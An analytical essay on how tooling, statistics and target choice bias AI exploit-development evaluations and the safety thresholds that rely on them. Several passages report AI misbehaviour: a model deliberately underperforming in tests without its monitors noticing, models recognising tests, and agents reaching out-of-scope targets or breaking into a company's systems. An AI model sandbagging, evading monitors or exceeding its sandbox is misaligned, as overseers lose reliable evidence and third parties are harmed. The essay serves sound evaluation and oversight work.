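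Suppose evaluators test an agent on 100 tasks with a debugger and on another 100 without one, and it solves about half of each set. The standard error of each score, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(5² + 5²), or about seven percentage points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of AI testing, gives the usual rule that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Here, that is 20 percentage points. The experiment would probably detect the hypothetical fall from 59% to 33%, but it would miss the fall from 59% to 50% about three times in four.

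Using the same tasks in both arms reduces chance variation in the comparison, because a hard bug is hard with or without the debugger. Two identical rounds in K-REPRO give an idea of how much variation remains. They scored 56% and 52%, and 18 of the 100 bugs changed outcome between rounds. If chance alone changes 18 outcomes, the standard error of the difference in scores is √18 bugs out of 100, or about 4.2 percentage points.

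The table applies that amount of variation to several designs. The costs assume K-REPRO's average of $4 per run.

| Tasks in each arm | Runs per task | Standard error | Detectable difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, different in each arm | 1 | 7.1 points | 20 points | $800 |
| 100, the same in both | 1 | 4.2 points | 12 points | $800 |
| 100, the same in both | 3 | 2.4 points | 7 points | $2,400 |
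| 100, the same in both | 10 | 1.3 points | 4 points | $8,000 |

The lower three rows apply only to those 100 bugs. Estimating whether a debugger helps with kernel bugs in general also requires allowing for the choice of bugs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls variation from the choice of questions data noise and variation between repeated attempts prediction noise. More runs reduce only prediction noise, but it was larger than data noise in most of the comparisons Wang measured on shared questions, so repetition is usually worthwhile. On a coding test with 164 problems, using shared questions and averaging repeated answers cut the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between two and four.

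When gdb was removed in K-REPRO, the stronger model went from 56 successes to 55. The standard error was 4.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of nine successes to a gain of seven. A debugger that added nine successes in 100 would be valuable, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. A non-significant result therefore does not show that an aid is useless.

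The statistical test matters too. When Pu and colleagues removed command-line utilities, the stronger model fell from 56 successes to 46. They report a p-value of 0.20, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Treating the two arms as separate sets of bugs gives that value. If 18 bugs changed outcome here as well, a test that compared each bug's results with and without the utilities would give about 0.03. The drop may still be chance, since the other model did slightly better without the utilities.

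Such variation is normal for agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 Python tasks. With identical set-ups, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text, and a small difference in wording could then lead to a different command and a different outcome. The variation remained even when the model's most likely next word was always chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36.

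Counting the best of three runs, as ExploitBench does, can also shrink or enlarge the effect an ablation measures. If removing an aid lowers the chance of building a primitive on some bug from 80% to 60% per run, the chance of at least one success in three runs falls only from 99% to 94%. On a harder bug, a fall from 10% to 5% per run becomes a fall from 27% to 14% over three runs. An ablation should therefore also report the average success rate per run. With that measure, three runs on each of ExploitBench's 41 bugs could be enough to detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, if outcomes varied as much as K-REPRO's.

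### Whose tools to match

Evaluators can calculate the bias in a capability estimate only after they have chosen the reference tools, budget and target. Under tooling parity, these are the ones a skilled person would use for the same task. That is a natural choice for V8 or the Linux kernel because anyone can copy the source, compile a debug build and turn protections off.

Other targets are less open. A phone may block modified operating systems and kernel debugging. Someone attacking a remote service may see only its replies, and a failed attempt could alert the operator. For targets like these, a harness that supplies debuggers and symbols would give the agent more than any human attacker has, and the tool part of the error would be positive. Pu and colleagues removed gdb partly to test how agents would perform on closed or restricted systems. ExploitGym has no Windows, iOS or Android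 targets, so its scores are a poor guide to how agents would perform on such systems.

Attackers can sometimes learn how a closed product works, though. Mythos Preview built exploits from Windows patches without the source code, and Shehada and Qian's agent developed its exploits on a virtual Android device before adapting them to real phones. The reference should include any substitute for the missing access that a determined person could get.

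A rival standard is to give the model the best tools an attacker could supply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, under which the effort put into getting the best from a model should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models". The policy mentions further training, teams of agents and whichever tools work best. The reviewers rate this fairly highly but point out that the company does not specify what resources it assumes attackers have.

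The standard means little without that detail, because attackers differ so much. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, guidance for evaluators from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes this point and lists differences in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. It also cites research in which better prompts, tools and agent programs improved results as much as five to 20 times more training compute would have.

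A well-funded group could go well beyond human parity in tools by building a kernel harness like K-REPRO's once, with a debugger designed for agents, and using it for thousands of bugs. A person with an ordinary account might get no exploits at all. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's default safety filters on, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. With the filters off, the same model succeeded 120 times.

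The kind of attacker an evaluation models can also change the scoring. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on ExploitGym, but only 157 counted because the rest did not come through the assigned bug. An attacker who only wants to get in would not care which bug the model used. The lower figure is still the right one for a software maker who wants to know how dangerous a particular bug is.

A third standard is to supply the aids that exist for the particular target. This is more realistic than using one list of tools for every target, but it takes more work because evaluators have to find out what people can see on each system. It also combines well with the attacker standard, and the most useful reference for a risk estimate is probably the best set-up that a specific kind of attacker could obtain for a specific target. Matching a skilled human's tools is then a sensible minimum for well-resourced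 attackers, who can hire such a person, and it remains the right choice for comparing models with people.

Comparing models adds another difficulty, because the best set-up for one model may not suit another. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI bodies, recommends grading every model's output in the same way but varying the prompts and settings if the aim is to find each model's best performance. The guide mainly covers simpler tests than exploit evaluations, but it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It also warns of overfitting. If evaluators tune their tools on the same bugs they use for the reported score, that score will overstate how well the model does on new bugs.

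### Whether stronger models lose more

The stage model suggests that the bias first grows with skill and then shrinks. Suppose a certain aid halves the chance of failure at each of five stages, whatever the model. These numbers are also invented:

| Pass rate per stage without the aid | Pass rate per stage with it | Overall without | Overall with | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 8 |
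| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 25 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 26 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 |

A weak model loses little without a debugger because it would fail at some other stage anyway, and a very strong model loses little because it hardly ever fails. Both losses are probably even smaller in practice, since weak models often can't use a debugger well and strong ones can work without one or build their own.

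The evidence fits this pattern loosely. On ExploitBench, keeping DeepSeek going after it tried to stop gained it 2.44 flags per run on the easier half and 1.20 on the harder half. Extra hours on ExploitGym helped Mythos Preview far more than the weaker Opus 4.6. At the high end of capability, the strongest models in the debugging experiments found nearly every planted mistake just by reading the code. None of these experiments varied exploitation tools across a range of models, so nobody knows where the peak is.

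The effect of a tool on a model's score probably depends on how hard the target is. GPT-6 Astra can't score any higher on the original ExploitBench, but its 39.0% on OpenAI's newer V8 bugs is in the range where the invented aid makes the most difference. An evaluator who measures how much a debugger helps one model on one set of bugs therefore can't use the result to correct the score of another model, or even of the same model on harder bugs.

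## Safety thresholds that rest on exploit evaluations

AI companies have to decide, sometimes within days, how to protect a new model before employees or customers use it, and exploit evaluations are a large part of the evidence. They can't wait until someone has measured how much a debugger adds to every score. If poor tools lower the score, a dangerous model may get protections designed for a weaker one. A score that is too high may lead to unnecessary restrictions, which can hinder permitted security work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI's stricter cyber restrictions on its GPT-6.2 models make them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for such work.

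### The thresholds and what they trigger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two cyber thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it removes the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks today, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

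A model reaches *Critical* if a "tool-augmented" version of it can, without human intervention, build working exploits for zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches *Critical* if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for this level.

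GPT-6 Astra was the first model to which OpenAI applied the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Smaller runs continued under tighter controls, so the pause was only partial, although the framework's wording suggests a complete halt. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 and released Astra two days later.

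Anthropic has relied less on a fixed cyber threshold. Through 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating but set no formal threshold for them. For other dangers, the Centre for the Governance of AI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions tied levels of capability to packages of safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. Under a policy like this, an exploit score presumably matters mostly as evidence in a risk report, which leaves more room for judgement about how to respond.

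The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a "critical capability level" for cyber, which a model reaches when it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google must then protect the model's weights more strictly and review a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before an outside release. Google also sets lower alert thresholds, which a model should cross first. Because the level is defined by harm, an exploit score can only be indirect evidence that a model has reached it.

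### Whether "tool-augmented" still applies

When OpenAI restated the Critical threshold in August and September, it left out "tool-augmented" and wrote only that "the model" can build the exploits. OpenAI doesn't seem to have meant to change the threshold, though the new wording would do so if taken literally, because a language model can't compile a program without tools. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI explains the designation by writing that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still cited the April 2025 version of the framework and included tools in its summary.

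OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August it announced that a revision was coming, but Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra both reached that level, apparently under the old version.

The threshold applies to the model and its tools together, so an evaluation that leaves out the debugger tests a weaker combination than the one the threshold describes. The framework doesn't list the tools, but OpenAI commits to approximating everything that the attackers it has in mind could get out of the model. It plans to use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available, which for exploit development goes beyond giving the model the same tools that human developers use.

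The phrase "without human intervention" also allows good tools. It excludes a person steering the agent during the run, but someone can still prepare the workspace beforehand. OpenAI's own expert-supervised tests of Astra followed this reading, since the agent had its tools from the start but got no technical advice.

One part of the framework is vulnerable to a poor harness. Every covered model first goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI has chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If the model stays below them, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group may conclude, without asking for a deeper investigation, that the model has reached neither High nor Critical. Yet OpenAI also writes that it treats any single attempt to bring out a model's ability as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". I agree,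 and so the committee should be reluctant to clear a model on automated results unless someone has checked the tools it was given.

### What a success or a failure can show

Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model can exploit the current release of a certain browser. They then test the model on one exploit. The table uses invented pass rates to show how the result should change their estimate.

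| Test | Pass rate if the model is capable | Pass rate if it isn't | Probability that it is capable after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tools, realistic target | 90% | 2% | 98% | 9% |
| Poor tools, realistic target | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Good tools, weakened target | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |

The last two columns are calculated with Bayes' rule. In the second row, for example, a capable model fails 60% of the time and an incapable one 98% of the time, so the probability that a model that fails is capable is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98), or 38%.

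Poor tools hardly weaken the evidence from a success, because the model would presumably have managed the exploit with better tools too. But a failure with poor tools lowers the estimate only from 50% to 38%, which is not nearly enough to call the model safe.

A weakened target has the opposite effect. After a success, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the model can't exploit the real browser. A failure is strong evidence that it can't, because a model that fails on an easier version is unlikely to succeed on the real one. A test meant to show that a model is dangerous therefore needs a realistic graded target, while a test meant to clear a model needs generous tools and can reasonably leave some mitigations off.

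Astra's browser exploit is an example of a success that needed checking. The first version worked only on the build with missing mitigations, which nobody uses. The version for the official release was much stronger evidence.

A success can also mislead when the target is realistic but old. OpenAI reports that in one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned V8 bug, then recalled a different published vulnerability, sketched a technique from it, and got code execution. This shows that the model can attack an outdated copy of V8, but it is little evidence that the model can attack a current one, where V8's developers have fixed both bugs.

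In August, OpenAI acted before it had a conclusive success, which is a sensible way to deal with the asymmetry. The "cannot rule out" standard requires evidence that a model is safe, so a failed exploit attempt does not clear the model if it is only weak evidence. But this works only if evaluators recognize that the evidence is weak, which they can't do without checking what the agent could use.

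### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

The table shows what the text of Astra's September system card discloses about the conditions in each kind of exploit test. FrontierCyber is a test by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers. Sandbox Bench is OpenAI's set of 22 challenges in software like that used in its internal systems.

| Test | Source code | Debug builds | Debugger | Mitigations on the graded target | Budget |
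|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Yes, with the patch | Undisclosed | Yes | Ordinary release protections where the old V8 version supports them | Five attempts per bug; other limits undisclosed |
| Newer V8 bugs | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| ExploitGym | Yes, with build materials | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Token cap, no time limit |
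| Sandbox Bench | Yes | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Browser, supervised by experts | Yes | Builds supplied, type undisclosed | Yes | Some missing at first, then the official release | 41 hours used, up to 64 subagents |
| Operating system, supervised by experts | Yes | Builds supplied, type undisclosed | Yes | "Hardened", details undisclosed | Up to 12 hours used, up to 64 subagents |
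| FrontierCyber | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Varied between targets, details undisclosed | Undisclosed |

Some of these gaps are easy to fill from other sources. Lee and Brumley describe ExploitBench's debug builds in detail, and OpenAI said in its September 1 announcement that the newer V8 test used official Chrome releases for Linux. It is harder to find out whether the mitigations were on for ExploitGym or whether Astra had a debugger there, because OpenAI doesn't state either.

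The number of attempts also affects the score. Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per bug, whereas OpenAI counted the best result over five. A model with only an even chance of exploiting each bug in any one attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time, and it would have better than a one-in-four chance of a perfect score on all 41 bugs. A perfect score alone therefore doesn't show that a model is reliable on each attempt, though Astra is probably much more reliable than this hypothetical model, since it got 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

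Missing details also make results hard to compare over time. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra got code execution in 39.0% of its attempts on the newer V8 bugs. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, Infobae reported 53.5% for the new model and 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra on what appears to be the same test. The new model improved by either 14.5 or 22 points, depending on which score is used for the older one. The older model's scores may differ because OpenAI changed the limits, repeated the runs or tested the model with different safeguards. The September score came from the version available to approved defenders, not the default one.

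In the same system card, OpenAI gives indicative thresholds for several biology tests, such as 36.4% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It gives none for the exploit tests, so outsiders can't tell what score would have counted as evidence that Astra was below Critical.

This made little difference for Astra, because OpenAI had seen it succeed on realistic targets. Astra also captured the flag in ten of Sandbox Bench's 22 challenges, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. All but one of the vulnerabilities in that set were zero-days. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and later reached the same conclusion about both GPT-6.2 models.

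Irregular's results do not clearly show exploits in "many hardened" systems, which the threshold requires. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. GPT-6.2 Astra also solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's November tests.

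The two kinds of evidence don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI equipped its agents generously, whereas Irregular's agents had no public internet access, and the system card doesn't list their tools or time limits. The Elite targets may be beyond Astra in any set-up, or only in Irregular's. One browser and one operating system are also a narrow basis for the word "many", even with Irregular's successful attacks on phones and cloud databases. But treating the model as Critical was safer than risking an underestimate of its abilities.

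### A government test with an unplanned head start

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where an agent must break into one machine after another. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) describes its newest range, Zero Energy. AISI modelled the likely threats to the network, had its security design reviewed, and did not plant a route for the agent to find. It ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Attacking a range is a broader test than exploiting one memory bug, but it raises the same questions about tools and targets.

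Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that weren't cut short by an infrastructure fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

The agents started closer to their goal than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration gave them access to more internal systems, though no login credentials. The runs therefore show what the models can do once an attacker is inside such a network, but not that the models could have got in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

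The misconfiguration makes Sol's failures more informative, because Sol failed even with the head start. AISI describes the Astra models' results as a minimum and suspects the models can do more. That reading is reasonable for the part of the attack the models carried out, but the results don't set a minimum for getting into the network from outside or avoiding a security team that is watching for intruders.

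AISI disclosed the mistake along with the 12 successes, so anyone using the results can account for the easier start.

### What official guidance asks for

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes choosing the prompts, tools and agent program, and sometimes training the model further. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, has the most specific official requirements for elicitation. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

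Signatories to the Code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation on models that could pose a systemic risk. Their elicitation has to match what the relevant attackers could manage and the conditions in which people will use the model, including equivalent access to tools. The Code doesn't mention debuggers or symbols, but a company that tested exploit development on V8 without a debugger would struggle to argue that it had matched a capable attacker, since debuggers are free to download.

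In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier AI law. OpenAI still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework, so the commitment to approximate an attacker's best efforts matters under both.

In the United States, guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. Its January 2025 draft on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, advises developers to account for what attackers could achieve by adding tools or training a model further. Like the EU's Code, it leaves developers to decide what this requires for a particular target. A regulator who wants to know whether an exploit test met either standard therefore needs someone to examine the harness.

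### Checking a harness for tooling parity

Evaluators could do most of this examination before the model is ready. They would first list the aids that a skilled exploit developer would want for the target. For V8, the list might include source code, debug and release builds, an object printer, a debugger, sanitizers, and a way to rebuild the engine without its sandbox. For a kernel, it would add a virtual machine, snapshots and KASAN. Evaluators would then record whether each aid is installed, whether the agent could obtain it during the run, and how long that would take. They should also record which missing aids an attacker would lack too, so that nobody later mistakes a realistic restriction for an oversight.

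An exploit developer should then try to solve one task through the agent's interface, with the same limits on each command's time and output. A good choice is a bug she hasn't studied that has a known working exploit. She would soon notice if the debugger couldn't attach to a running process or if half of its output was missing. In the K-REPRO experiments, she might have discovered that a kernel build lacked an option the bug needed. She should get more time overall than the agent because she types and reads more slowly, and the aim is to test the set-up, not her speed.

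Her experience won't settle everything, because an agent may be able to do without a display that she needs, or may not think to use a tool that she would open immediately. Evaluators can check the run logs for both. They could count the runs in which the agent opened the debugger, the debugger commands that timed out, and the times the harness cut off the output. They could also list what the agent tried to install and read its last few steps before it gave up.

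Logs sometimes show that an agent used tools nobody supplied. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an agent looking for flaws in a mobile device's applications built its own pipeline to download and disassemble their code, and adapted it to its environment. A list of installed programs would therefore have understated the tools available to the agent.

Low debugger use is ambiguous because the agent may not have needed a debugger. Testing the agent without one can show whether it did. For a safety decision, evaluators should also test added aids, because removing the current debugger doesn't show how much an attacker could gain by building a better one. The agent should attempt the same tasks with and without each aid, ideally tasks that the model solves some of the time.

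None of this would catch a model that fails on purpose. When OpenAI told GPT-6.2 Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model also showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test. Evaluators need separate tests for deliberate underperformance. Under the framework, OpenAI should either overcome such behaviour or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

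The last step is to publish the settings. An entry for one test could be as short as this invented example:

| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Graded target | Current release build, all default mitigations on, fresh machine for each attempt |
| Development copy | Source, symbols, debug and release builds; agent may switch off any mitigation |
| Debugger | gdb with a heap viewer; sessions stay open; output limit 20,000 characters |
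| Budget | 600 turns, no time limit, three runs per bug |
| Human check | One developer solved two of three tasks through the agent's interface |
| Observed use | Debugger opened in 64% of runs; 3% of its commands timed out |
| Effect of removing the debugger | Four points lower, 95% interval from 11 lower to 3 higher |

If a harness fails the check, the evaluators can repair it and run the test again. If there is no time for that, a low score doesn't rule out the capability. Under OpenAI's practice in August, being unable to rule it out would be enough to start strengthening the safeguards.

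### Cost, secrecy and thresholds already crossed

These checks take money and scarce experts, and companies release models every few weeks. The computing cost is the smaller problem. An ExploitBench ablation with GPT-5.5 would cost about $1,200 for each version of the harness, and a median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

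The exploit developer's time is harder to find, but after checking a harness once, she needs to recheck it only when someone changes the tools or limits. Each new model needs its own ablation. A company that can't run one for every release could do so only when a low score would justify weaker safeguards. A week-long ablation adds little if the model has already exploited the official release of a browser.

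A second worry is that detailed disclosures could help attackers. OpenAI withholds the names, detailed configurations and exploit mechanics of the targets in its expert-supervised tests because some systems may still be unpatched. That justifies withholding those details, but not most of the settings in the example above. OpenAI disclosed that Astra had source code and debuggers without naming the browser. Where even the type of target is sensitive, a company could give the full record to outside reviewers and publish their judgement of whether the tools were adequate.

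Better tools can also make the test more dangerous. In July, agents running ExploitGym broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later built a simulated version of the benchmark with tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried. Evaluators therefore have good reason to cut agents off from the internet, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access as the responsible approach for now.

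Evaluators can isolate a machine and still provide a debugger by installing gdb, symbols and finished builds before they disconnect it, as ExploitBench largely does. But an evaluator might block downloads for good security reasons and forget that agents had been downloading their debugger. Updating the list of aids whenever the network rules change would catch this.

The hardest objection to answer is that the strongest models have already passed the thresholds. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so a higher exploit score for its next flagship wouldn't trigger anything new in the current framework. Better tools in the evaluation would therefore add little to OpenAI's decision about how the framework applies to that model.

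But OpenAI also has to classify its smaller models, and other developers have to classify theirs. GPT-6.1 Terra, which reached Critical, costs $1 per million input tokens, an eighth of what OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. As cheaper models approach the thresholds, more classifications will involve models that succeed only occasionally, and the choice of tools can matter most for those models. If a developer wrongly classifies a model as below a threshold and releases its weights, the developer can't take them back or stop users from adding a better debugger.

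OpenAI may also need to measure its competitors' models. Its framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections, provided OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" the release and the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. If the competitor's model succeeded on a realistic target, that would be good evidence that it is capable enough to meet the threshold, but a failure in a harness built for OpenAI's own models would prove very little, since the competitor's model may need different tools.
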